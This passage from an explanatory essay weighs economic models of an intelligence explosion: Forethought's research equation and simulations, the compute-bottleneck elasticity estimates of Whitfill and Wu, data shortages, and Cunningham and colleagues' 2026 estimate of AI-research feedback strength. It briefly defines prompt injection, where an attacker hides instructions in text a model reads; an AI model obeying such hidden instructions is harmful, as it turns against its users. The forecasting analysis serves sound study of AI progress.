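These were moments when the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. A researcher in the middle of a project doesn't know which kind of moment they are in, and if they always followed the model's advice, they would also give up many good decisions. The test supports the claim that models are improving at this skill, but not the claim that they could already replace the researcher's judgement.

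Evidence since March counts against Lambert's view of how much work AI can take over, and less clearly against his view of the consequences. The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent. Even on a subjective scale, that rise is hard to reconcile with his claim that agents can do only narrow optimization. The 30,000 agents at Anthropic also answer part of his second objection, because agents can now assign tasks to other agents and a person need not think of every task. But the tasks may still not be worth doing, and the agents may still duplicate one another's ideas.

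Anthropic's experience supports Lambert's point about friction. Besides the bottleneck in code review, its staff now produce more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Anthropic suggests that organizations may get better at finding and removing such bottlenecks.

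## Forethought's projection of fully automated AI research

Lambert and Anthropic disagree about whether people will keep doing part of the research. Forethought, a non-profit that studies the consequences of advanced AI, has worked out what might happen if AI did all of it. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the argument in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and Davidson and Tom Houlden simulated the scenario later that year in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Both papers assume that AI can do every research task at a frontier company and that the company's stock of chips stays constant, so all further progress has to come from better algorithms.

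Davidson and Houlden think there is about a 60 percent chance that such a company would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would fit in more than ten. These odds depend mainly on how much faster research goes once automation is complete, and on how quickly improvements become harder to find after that.

### The research equation

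The model uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for innovation in general, and which Cunningham and colleagues also take as their starting point:

growth rate of A = L^λ · A^(−β).

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ describes crowding. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, progress is only 1.4 times as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1 and the team stays the same, the growth rate of efficiency halves each time efficiency doubles.

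Forethought combines the two exponents into one number, r = λ/β, which is how many times efficiency doubles when the total research input to date doubles. Suppose a field has had 1,000 researcher-years of work. If λ is 1, another 1,000 would multiply efficiency by 2^r, which is 1.6 if r is 0.7, 2 if r is 1, and 2.5 if r is 1.3.

For a team of constant size, growth slows at all three values. The difference between them matters only when the number of researchers grows along with efficiency.

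### When better algorithms add researchers

A company with fully automated research runs its AI researchers on chips. If doubling the efficiency of its algorithms (A) lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, its research labor (L) also doubles. But each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last if λ is 1.

At r = 1, the next doubling needs twice as much work as the last one, but the company has twice the workforce, so it takes the same time. At r = 1.3, the next doubling needs 1.7 times as much work and takes 15 percent less time. At r = 0.7, it needs 2.7 times as much work and takes 35 percent longer.

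Months per doubling of efficiency, if the first takes one month:

| r | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 53 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 5.4 |

Ten doublings make a gain of about 1,000-fold, which is three years of ordinary AI progress if effective compute has lately grown about 10-fold a year. The company would make that gain in under six months at r = 1.3, but would need more than four years at r = 0.7, longer than ordinary progress takes with the help of new chips.

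For r = 1.3, the equation implies that the doublings shorten so fast that infinitely many fit into seven months. Algorithms can't become infinitely efficient, so Davidson and Houlden assume that returns diminish faster as software approaches its limits. In their simulations, r can therefore start above 1 and later fall below it, which ends the acceleration.

The result also depends on λ, because each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. If λ is 0.6 and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last, instead of 35 percent. With the same λ and an r of 1.3, each doubling is 9 percent shorter than the last, instead of 15 percent.

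The equation also assumes that more efficient training leads to more research labour. A cheaper training method doesn't by itself make the finished model cheaper to run, but a company can use it to train a smaller model of the same ability, which costs less to run, or a better model whose work is worth more.

### How large r is

When research input and efficiency both grow steadily, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of the input. Staff at the frontier companies grew 2- to 3-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, or 1.0 to 1.6 doublings a year. If efficiency grew 3-fold a year, it doubled 1.6 times a year, and r is between 1.0 and 1.6.

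That estimate is fragile. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency grows between 2-fold and 50-fold a year, with a best guess of 10-fold. r would be 0.6 if efficiency doubled while staff tripled, and 3.3 if efficiency grew 10-fold while staff doubled. The calculation also attributes the whole gain to researchers, although the companies were adding chips for experiments at the same time. If chips were the only input that mattered, 3.3-fold yearly growth in chips would imply an r of about 0.9.

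Davidson and Houlden use a similarly wide range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. Historical data on other kinds of software don't narrow this range much. Erdil and colleagues made the best-known attempt in 2024. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, report that this study found r may exceed 1, but they describe the evidence as imperfect and mixed across fields.

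If every value between 0.4 and 3.6 is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, r has a 58 percent chance of being above 1. This is close to the 60 percent chance of three years of progress in one year, but the two events differ, because a company can also reach that pace at exactly r = 1 if its algorithms improve six times as fast as before. It needs six times rather than three because growth in computing power, which has supplied roughly half of recent progress, has stopped in this scenario. The 60 and 20 percent estimates therefore rest on judgements about r and the initial speed-up, and the simulations show what those judgements imply without adding evidence for them. The estimates also assume full automation, so they don't cover whether or when it will happen.

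### The jump at full automation

Forethought treats the initial speed-up and the later acceleration as separate questions, and its *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* explains the distinction without equations. The value of r determines how long each doubling takes relative to the one before, but not how long the first one takes.

Completing the automation can greatly shorten that first doubling. The earlier 100-day project took 28 days when people still did 20 days' worth of the work. If AI also does that part ten times as fast, the project takes 10 days. The speedup rises from 3.6-fold to 10-fold because none of the work is still done at human speed.

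Suppose automation also gives the company 100 times as much research labour, while its chips for experiments stay the same. With Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55, research goes about 13 times as fast. With the low alternative of 0.3, it goes 4 times as fast. If the exponent equals the share of the budget spent on salaries, and that share is 20 percent, research goes only 2.5 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden's range for the initial speed-up is 2- to 32-fold, centred on 8.

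At an ordinary pace of 3-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency doubles every seven and a half months. An 8-fold jump in that pace shortens the doubling time to about one month, which is where the table above starts. Even at r = 0.7, the first five doublings take only ten months and multiply efficiency by 32, as much as three years of ordinary progress. But each doubling is slower than the last, and the eighth takes eight months. After about 20 months, the company's algorithms would be improving no faster than before full automation.

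A technical note on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, gives a larger figure. Its model produces 3.5 years of progress in the first year after full automation, with r at 0.7 and no growth in compute, according to *Unbundling the intelligence explosion*, a blog post that appears to be machine-written. The post doesn't give the initial jump or define a year of progress, and the result depends heavily on both. In the simple equation with λ at 1, a jump of about 9-fold produces 3.5 years of *algorithmic* progress. If the figure covers all AI progress, half of which usually comes from more compute, the jump has to be 55-fold, or 22-fold if λ is 0.6.

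AI Futures Project's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* supports a large speedup with a thought experiment about three companies that have the same total amount of compute. NormalCorp resembles a present-day AI company. SlowCorp has a fiftieth of NormalCorp's working time, a fifth of its staff and less able researchers. AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's working time, 50 times its staff, and only world-class researchers and engineers. The post's guess is that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total progress in at most a tenth of the time. Labour increases at least as much from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp as from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so on this argument the speedup should be comparable.

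The word "jump" may still mislead, because AI is taking over research gradually and part of the gain arrives before full automation. If AI has already doubled researchers' output, as Kwa's note suggests for Anthropic, that doubling is part of the total speedup over unaided human research, and full automation won't add it again.

### The compute bottleneck

The main objection is the compute bottleneck. Its severity depends on how well labour can replace the computing power that experiments need. For example, a company might have 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a week. If every idea needs its own experiment, labour and compute are complements, and hiring 900 more researchers achieves almost nothing because the company can still test only 100 ideas a week. If the additional researchers can work out on paper most of what they would have learned from an experiment, labour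 and compute are substitutes, and the company can make much faster progress with the same chips.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, which Kwa's note used for coding and other work, measures this too. Below 1 the inputs are complements, and above 1 they are substitutes. If labour and compute start out equally important, research speeds up by the following factors when labour grows and compute stays fixed:

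| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |

At σ = 0.5, no amount of labour can more than double the speed of research. Cutting labour to a fiftieth makes research 25 times slower, while multiplying it by 50 makes research only about twice as fast. This weakens the argument from the three companies, because AutomatedCorp might not do very well even if SlowCorp would obviously do badly.

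Whitfill and Wu put this choice into the research equation and derive the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in each case. If σ is above 1, r has to exceed 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight in research has to exceed 1. With Redwood Research's weight of 0.55, r would then have to be above 1.8, and with a weight of 0.2, above 5.

If σ is below 1, acceleration requires ideas to become *easier* to find as algorithms improve. In that case a human team of constant size would have been enough to start an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. A strong enough compute bottleneck therefore not only delays the effect but also lowers the effective r as AI labour accumulates and limits the jump at full automation.

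### What four companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu, economists at MIT and Yale, tried to infer σ from how companies reacted as computing became cheaper. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers' pay, a company trying to minimize the cost of a given amount of research will use more compute per researcher, and σ determines how much more. If pay doubles relative to the price of compute, compute per researcher doubles at σ = 1 and stays the same at σ = 0.

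The data consist of 27 company-year observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, although the years listed for the four companies add up to 25. In the baseline version, which counts compute in the ordinary way, the estimate of σ is 2.58. At that value, a company uses six times as much compute per researcher when researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of compute, so labour and compute are strong substitutes.

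The other version counts experiments close in size to a frontier model. Frontier models keep growing, so a chip-hour covers a smaller part of such an experiment each year. Whitfill and Wu therefore divide research compute by the compute used to train released models. They then estimate σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the company could also run more near-frontier experiments.

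The same history supports both answers. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, which looks like switching to a cheaper substitute. But the price of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. If those experiments are the true input, companies were spending more on something that had become more expensive, as they would if they had no substitute for it.

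Random noise doesn't explain the disagreement. Even with the larger of Whitfill and Wu's two error estimates for each result, the 95 percent ranges are about 1.3 to 3.9 and −0.9 to 0.7, so neither includes 1.

The data are a bigger problem. Whitfill and Wu's only source for research compute was a report that OpenAI spent one dollar on it in 2024 for every three it spent on training. They applied that ratio to all four companies in every year, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data, although the second version is supposed to measure how companies trade those experiments against labour. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". The ratio is doubtful even for OpenAI in 2024, since the line between research and training is unclear.

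The other inputs are rough too. The headcounts include sales and operations staff. Average pay comes from financial statements for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years, but most of the other pay figures come from job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources. Companies may also hire people and buy chips in response to the same promising result, in which case prices didn't cause the shift.

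The baseline uses better data, but adding the size of frontier training runs to the calculation lowered its estimate of σ from 2.58 to about zero. The estimate should have stayed the same if the baseline described research correctly. The study can't show which version is right, but it narrows the dispute to whether useful experiments have to grow along with the frontier model.

### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

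One reply to the bottleneck argument is that experiments can be small. If researchers can predict a method's effect on a frontier model from a run a thousandth of the size, the compute for one full-sized test is enough for 1,000 small ones. Whitfill and Wu consider this in their second version and find that it makes no difference as long as the ratio stays fixed, because companies already have this advantage today. The reply works only if AI keeps getting better at extrapolating. If it could learn as much from runs a ten-thousandth of the size, for instance, the company could run ten times as many experiments on the same chips.

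*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives some support to both sides. Most minor gains held at every size tested, but very small experiments would have understated the largest gains.

The other reply is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. Karpathy's agent tried about 700 changes to nanochat and kept 20. If it had recognized half of the failures in advance, it would have found the same 20 improvements in 360 runs. An agent with perfect foresight would still have to run the 20 successful experiments to confirm them, so foresight could reduce the number of runs by a factor of 35 at most. Going beyond that would require better ideas or cheaper experiments. The saving would be enough for a large jump, but not for indefinite acceleration.

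More data like Whitfill and Wu's may not resolve this, since companies have usually added staff and chips together. Later in 2025, Whitfill and Anson Ho of Epoch AI called for direct experiments instead. A company could give several teams the same research problem and randomly vary how many chips and agents each team gets. By the table's figures, ten times as many agents with the same chips would make a team 1.8 times as fast at σ = 0.5 and 4.3 times as fast at σ = 2, a difference that a careful trial could detect. Extrapolating from such a trial to 1,000 times as many agents would be riskier, because σ may not stay constant over so wide a range.

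Cunningham and colleagues list research inference as a separate possible bottleneck. In Forethought's model, better algorithms relieve it because the same chips can run more AI researchers. Better algorithms don't relieve the shortage of near-frontier experiments in the same way. Whitfill and Wu note that a more efficient algorithm raises the effective compute of experiments and frontier training runs by the same proportion, so a company that trains larger effective models can run no more near-frontier tests than before.

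### Data that nobody has collected

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a different shortage, a lack of training examples. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy organization GovAI, argues that AI research requires many skills that take real-world experience to learn, such as coordinating dozens of research projects or operating enormous computing clusters. Much of that knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has done, so making models learn more from each example wouldn't help where no examples exist.

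Companies could create the data, but Reed expects this to take months or years. He imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work aloud. Gathering enough recordings would take months, the first attempt to train on them would fail, and developers would then need more time to learn how to use them. He thinks such delays could lengthen an intelligence explosion by several years.

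Peter McIntyre sees a similar limit in current work. His company, Trajectory Labs, builds reinforcement learning tasks that train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads. Designing these tasks requires experts in attacking AI systems, and there are few good ones to hire.

Davidson replies that AI can generate much of its own data where checking an answer is easier than finding it, as in mathematics and programming. He also expects AI researchers to discover ways of learning from far fewer examples, which humans show is possible: a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. An efficient way of learning developed on digital tasks could then work in other fields with only a little human data. Davidson expects the market to "find a way" to provide the data, as the companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data.

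His comparison with people shows that efficient learning is possible, but not that automated researchers would discover how to achieve it within months. Reed thinks they would be weakest at work such as inventing new paradigms. Cunningham and colleagues give a more measurable reason for optimism, citing Ho and colleagues' argument that most algorithmic progress has helped models get more out of the same data. But that work covers language models up to 2023, when developers could still draw on a huge supply of existing text, so it is weaker evidence about records of expert work that don't exist yet.

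A data shortage can lower r if it keeps recurring. If AI has to wait a year for recordings of expert work but can then teach itself, the whole process starts a year later and r is unchanged. If every generation of AI needs new material from the same small group of experts, their time becomes a fixed input, like the stock of chips. More AI labour would then add less and less, and the effective r would fall. Reed's TSMC example is mostly about delay, while the shortage McIntyre describes could recur with each new skill.

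The data objection is also weaker for AI research than for AI's effect on the wider world, because programming is unusually easy to check and the experts work at the AI companies. An AI system could get very good at improving algorithms while still lacking the experience to manage a factory.

### The length of a training run

New algorithms make AI researchers better only after a company has trained a model with them. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4.5 took 90 to 165 days, so a company whose algorithms improve twofold every month would find several more improvements before a training run of that length ended.

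A company can shorten its training runs by giving up some capability. If a new method is four times as efficient, the company can train a model with four times the effective compute in the same time, or one with twice the effective compute in half the time. If it chooses the second option after every such improvement, starting from a run of 120 days, the following runs take 60, 30 and 15 days, and the total never exceeds 240 days, however many runs there are.

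Using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs slows the acceleration, because that part doesn't increase the AI workforce. With λ at 1 and r at 1.3, the company can shorten its training runs as fast as its research speeds up by using about 12 percent of each gain, counted in doublings. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 8 percent less time than the last, instead of 15 percent. But the threshold remains at r = 1, so training time delays self-sustaining acceleration without preventing it. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes longer than the last anyway, and the length of a training run matters mainly in the first months.

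Companies also don't need a new pretraining run for every improvement, because they can continue reinforcement learning on an existing model. But this also takes time, and it may not be able to use every new method. A change to the network's design, for example, usually requires training from scratch.

The delay would be most serious if models can acquire deep new skills only in training, not while they work. A thousand copies of a model might then reason very quickly for three months without improving their research judgement. If that judgement was already as good as a leading researcher's, the company would still make much faster progress. If it was only just good enough to replace people, the first year of full automation might bring little more progress than the year before.

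## The 2026 estimate of how strong the feedback is

Forethought's model begins once AI does all the research, but in 2026 people still do part of it. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, estimated whether AI's current contribution to research is already enough to keep progress accelerating. Their figures imply that a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency leads to a further gain of about 0.6 percent, through AI's help with research. Progress speeds up on its own only if this number, the feedback strength, is above 1.

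The estimate is rough. In a note for METR, two of the nine call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They also say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Once around the loop

More efficient algorithms produce a more capable model, the model adds to the research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms. The feedback strength is the product of the responses at each step:

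feedback strength = capability gained from efficiency × research effort gained from capability × efficiency gained from research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They estimate that models gain 6.5 points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency, so 1 percent more efficiency adds about 0.065 points and a tenfold increase adds about 15. They put the return to research at 1, which means a lasting 1 percent increase in research effort eventually raises efficiency by 1 percent.

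These two numbers determine how useful AI has to be for the loop to break even. After a 1 percent gain in efficiency, the next model scores 0.065 points higher. Those 0.065 points must raise research effort by 1 percent, so a full point must raise it by 1/0.065, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research about 15 percent more productive.

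The economists roughly estimate that the actual gain has been 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. This gives a feedback strength of 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.59.

### The return to research

The return to research is Forethought's r, the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort when both are steady. Effort combines researchers, experimental compute and research inference, each weighted by its share of spending. Nobody outside the companies knows those shares, but Cunningham and colleagues don't need them because they assume that staff and chips both grow about 3-fold a year, which makes the average 3-fold whatever the shares are. Efficiency also grows 3-fold a year in the estimate they use, so the return is 1.

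That estimate, by Ho and colleagues, covers only pretraining and ends in 2023, while the staff figures begin in 2022. ECI scores, on the other hand, describe finished models, which have also been through reinforcement learning. An estimate for all stages of training would match them better, but the two that the paper cites are far apart. Replacing the 3-fold figure and keeping everything else the same gives these results:

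| Yearly growth in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point | Feedback strength at 9 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining, small models | 0.37 | 42 percent | 0.22 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining, frontier models | 0.83 | 18 percent | 0.49 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 1.0 | 15 percent | 0.59 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages | 1.1 | 13 percent | 0.67 |
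| 10-fold | All stages, Epoch AI's best guess | 2.1 | 7 percent | 1.2 |

If efficiency has been growing faster than about 6.5-fold a year and effort has not, the conclusion changes, and the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself.

But effort has probably been growing faster too, because the share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding inference rose 100-fold in six months. If this inference averaged even 5 percent of research spending over those months, effort grew about 40 percent faster than the calculation assumes. With efficiency still growing 3-fold a year, the return would be only 0.7. A high estimate of recent progress therefore can't simply replace the old one, because the 3-fold figure for effort leaves out the AI labour that produced part of that progress.

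The return may also be falling. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated their own model of the loop and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. They also found that each unit of progress has cost more than the last.

### From efficiency to capability

The 6.5-point figure comes from comparing models' ECI scores with the compute used to train them. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency helps a model as much as doubling its training compute. They consider this the best measured part of the loop because the relationship between compute and ECI scores has been close to a straight line across many orders of magnitude.

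The assumption fails if better algorithms help mainly in larger training runs, as the work on LSTMs and transformers suggests they do. The paper describes an extreme case in which an improvement helps only while there is enough compute to exploit it. In that case, with a fixed stock of chips, capability would stop rising however good the algorithms became.

However, the bias towards large runs may reflect what researchers were looking for. Companies were buying more chips every year, so they had little reason to study methods for small runs, and they couldn't test methods for runs too large for them to carry out. If chips became scarce, AI researchers could concentrate on getting more out of small runs, as academic groups already do.

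### What an ECI point is worth in research

The weakest part of the estimate is how research effort responds to capability, and Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no direct evidence for it. They start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with Claude Code in February 2025. Because studies from that time did not clearly show any benefit to engineers, Cunningham and colleagues set the uplift at 1, meaning no gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They pair that gap with the 4-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview, which works out to 9 percent growth per point.

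The calculation's two endpoints don't quite match, because the staff were describing Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. The economists also think the 4-fold figure is very likely too high. That figure describes people's own output, whereas the formula requires the effect on the whole research effort, most of which may be computing power. For these reasons, 9 percent is closer to an upper limit than to a central estimate.

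However, this figure is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point has been rising. Suppose the first eight points raised output only 1.3-fold and the last eight supplied the rest of the 4-fold gain. Each recent point would then be worth about 15 percent, which is the threshold. So a self-sustaining loop could begin while the average since 2025 is still below the threshold.

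The paper's second estimate of the same quantity is based on what companies spend. A more capable model can do the work of several less capable ones. Older studies of the trade-off between training and inference imply that one ECI point is worth roughly 15 to 30 percent more research inference. Multiplying this by the share of research spending that goes to inference gives the effect on total research effort. Even at 30 percent, the feedback would reach the threshold only if inference took about half of all research spending. If inference takes 10 percent, a point adds only 1.5 to 3 percent to research effort, and the feedback strength is between 0.1 and 0.2.

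This method assumes that companies have already bought the best mix of inputs, because only then do spending shares measure usefulness. That is doubtful when a share can grow 100-fold in half a year. The 15 to 30 percent figure also combines results from two separate studies that used different tasks and older models. Still, the gap between 0.1 and 0.6 gives a fair idea of how little is known about this step.

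### What a strength below 1 does

Cunningham and colleagues only compare their estimate with the threshold. Further arithmetic with their numbers shows that a feedback loop below the threshold can still have a large effect.

Suppose a company hires staff and buys chips that would, without any feedback, eventually raise efficiency by 10 percent. At a strength of 0.59, the better models bring back another 5.9 percent, that gain brings back 3.5 percent, the next 2.1 percent, and so on. The total approaches 24 percent. In general, the loop multiplies the effect of an outside push by

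1/(1 − 0.59) = 2.4.

The same holds for a push that continues year after year. If growth in staff and chips alone would make efficiency rise 3-fold a year, the feedback loop would eventually make it rise about 14-fold a year, which is 2.4 times as many doublings. In the research equation from Forethought's model, with no crowding among researchers (λ = 1), after one year of feedback at this strength efficiency would double 1.6 times as often as it would without feedback, rising to 2.1 times as often after two years and 2.3 times after three.

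If the company's staff and chips stay constant, progress still slows with feedback of 0.59, but more gradually than it would without feedback. The growth rate halves each time efficiency rises 5.4-fold, instead of each time efficiency doubles.

The multiplier rises steeply as the strength of the feedback approaches 1. If an ECI point is worth 12 percent more research effort, the strength is 0.78 and the multiplier is 4.5. At 14 percent, the strength is 0.91 and the multiplier is 11. An outside observer would have trouble telling a loop with a strength of 0.91 from one slightly above 1, since both would produce several years of dramatic acceleration.

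Overall progress gains less than efficiency does, because training compute contributes as well. If training compute grows 4- to 5-fold a year, making efficiency grow 2.4 times as fast makes effective compute grow only about 1.6 times as fast. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert saw a 20 percent chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a person with a record of accurate predictions) saw an 8 percent chance. By the same arithmetic, a tripling needs a strength of about 0.83. (These figures leave out one effect that would add to the push: larger training runs also produce better AI researchers.)

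### Acceleration that stays narrow or stalls

A strength above 1 would guarantee faster growth in algorithmic efficiency, but not in everything people want from AI. The loop depends only on the skills that improve algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities and distinguish from the broad ones that raise economic output. Narrow capabilities might improve much faster in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as programming, mathematics and the tuning of training code, while AI improves at its usual pace on work that is harder to check.

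Whether broad skills accelerate depends on how much each efficiency gain improves them. Suppose every 1 percent rise in efficiency increases the growth rate of efficiency by 0.1 percent, so the loop accelerates. If the same rise also reduces the effect of further efficiency gains on broad skills by 0.2 percent, broad skills grow more slowly each year. This could happen if better training methods were enough for AI to surpass people at optimization, but other kinds of work required data that nobody had collected.

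Current models fit this pattern to some extent. The paper notes that they generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimization problem but often fail at complex debugging. Naam, who doubts that an intelligence explosion is near, also expects superhuman AI in fields where machines can check the answers. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research is such a field. Noahpinion reports that he thinks it resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI suddenly became very good, where persistence uncovers many easy gains. If he is right, the loop could be strong even if AI remains mediocre at other work. A narrow system might also happen to find a method that makes models learn better in general, which would spread the acceleration to other fields.

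The loop can also stall within AI research and produce only a short burst of faster progress. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI improves only one of them. The effect of further improvements is proportional to that process's share of total compute. Once AI has made that process three times as efficient, its share has fallen from a half to a quarter. The strength of a loop that started at 1.2 has then fallen to 0.6, although training still needs two-thirds of the original compute. Progress resumes if AI learns to improve the other process, so there might be several short bursts instead of one long acceleration.

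### Revenue and new chips

So far the calculation has treated chips as an outside input. If the loop also includes the chips that companies buy with revenue from better models, the feedback is stronger. Its strength can then exceed 1 even if AI's help with research would not be enough alone.

Cunningham and colleagues don't estimate this contribution, which would require five more elasticities, including how strongly capability raises revenue. They expect the economic loops to be slower. Their other figures allow a rough check. To raise the total from 0.59 to 1 through training compute alone, each ECI point would have to bring in about 6 percent more money for chips (0.063 × 6.5 = 0.41). They report that revenue at AI companies has grown about 3-fold a year. With efficiency growing 3-fold and training compute 4- to 5-fold, models should gain about 17 points a year, which works out to 6 or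 7 percent more revenue per point.

That would put the combined loop at about 1, where growth is steady, and chips bought for experiments would push it higher. But the comparison leans toward a high estimate because it attributes all the growth in revenue to better models, when some of it came from customers slowly adopting models that already existed. It also relies on the 4-fold uplift.

New chips also need buildings and power. According to the paper, local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion have been cancelled over three years. Delays like these affect this loop more than the research loop, because an agent can try a new algorithm on chips a company already has.

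### Why Naam's estimate is lower

Naam concludes that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This puts its strength between 0.1 and 0.2, which would multiply an outside push by only 1.1 to 1.25. The loop would have to be just 1.7 times stronger according to Cunningham and colleagues' figures.

Much of the gap between the two can come from the value assigned to an ECI point. The table below varies only the assumption about research effort, keeping the return to research at 1 and the response of capability at 6.5 points. It shows how sensitive the result is to that assumption and does not reconstruct Naam's method.

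| Assumption about AI's help | Effort per ECI point | Feedback strength | How many times stronger it must become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold uplift, all of it counts | 9 percent | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| 4-fold uplift, staff speed has a weight of 0.55 | 4.9 percent | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 2-fold uplift, all of it counts | 4.4 percent | 0.29 | 3.5 |
| 2-fold uplift, staff speed has a weight of 0.55 | 2.4 percent | 0.16 | 6.4 |
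| 4-fold uplift, staff speed has a weight of 0.2 | 1.8 percent | 0.11 | 8.8 |
| Research inference is 10 percent of spending | 1.5 to 3 percent | 0.1 to 0.2 | 5 to 10 |

The weight of 0.55 is Redwood Research's guess, and 0.2 is what a company would have if a fifth of its research budget went to salaries. Either a modest uplift combined with a moderate compute bottleneck, or a severe bottleneck alone, is enough to produce Naam's range, so the range doesn't depend on extreme assumptions. A higher return to research would partly offset these effects. If efficiency grew 10-fold a year while effort still grew 3-fold, every feedback strength in the table would roughly double.

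The evidence Naam cites concerns the same step. His follow-up article, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, notes that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold, which is about 7 percent more experiments per doubling of tokens. If the only result of a 16-point rise in ECI were a 1.6-fold gain in research effort, each point would increase research effort by 3 percent and the strength of the feedback would be 0.19.

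The number of experiments is a poor measure of research effort, though. Researchers can learn more by choosing better experiments, without running more of them, and a company's supply of chips limits how many it can run. OpenAI's models may also have gained fewer than 16 points while token use was rising. If they gained eight, the estimated strength of the feedback doubles to about 0.4. Naam says that better data could change his conclusion and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

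### Whether more agents help

Cheaper inference creates another feedback loop. AI can make models less expensive to run, so a company can run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers can improve both training and inference. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop adds to the main one and could push total feedback above 1. The loop's strength depends on how much the additional AI researchers contribute.

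METR's measurements on the NanoGPT speedrun suggest that AI agents contribute little beyond a point. Based on interviews with contributors, each 1 percent speedup costs about $2,500 in human labour. An agent's first improvements cost much less, but its progress nearly stopped once the run had cost a few thousand dollars. The agent's curve comes from a single run, so its exact level is unreliable, but the flattening matches the results of other agents that tuned small models.

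Naam argues that this is typical of hard problems. On the evidence he reviews, returns to running more agents are at best logarithmic, meaning that every tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount of progress. If ten agents produce one unit of progress, a thousand produce three and a million produce six. Models that predict an intelligence explosion assume far higher returns. Naam notes that a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast.

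OpenAI announced that around 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in an 88-hour run. This seems to contradict him. He answers that the number of agents doesn't show what the additional ones achieved, because a run with 100 agents might have failed or might have succeeded a few weeks later.

Naam also accepts that more agents can solve many separate problems faster. This matters for AI research because most of the speedup in the NanoGPT contest came from many fairly shallow changes, which agents could look for in parallel. His argument is stronger against the claim that more agents will produce a breakthrough like the transformer.

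### A reproduction number for AI research

A physicist can describe a nuclear chain reaction, and an epidemiologist an outbreak, by asking whether each event causes more than one further event. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies the same idea to AI. His "recursive reproduction number" is

R = χa/σ.

Here a is the amount by which a small gain in capability could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that remains after testing, review and integration into the next model, and σ is how much harder the same gain makes further progress. If a is 1.5 times σ but χ is only 0.5, R is 0.75 and the gain fades over successive generations.

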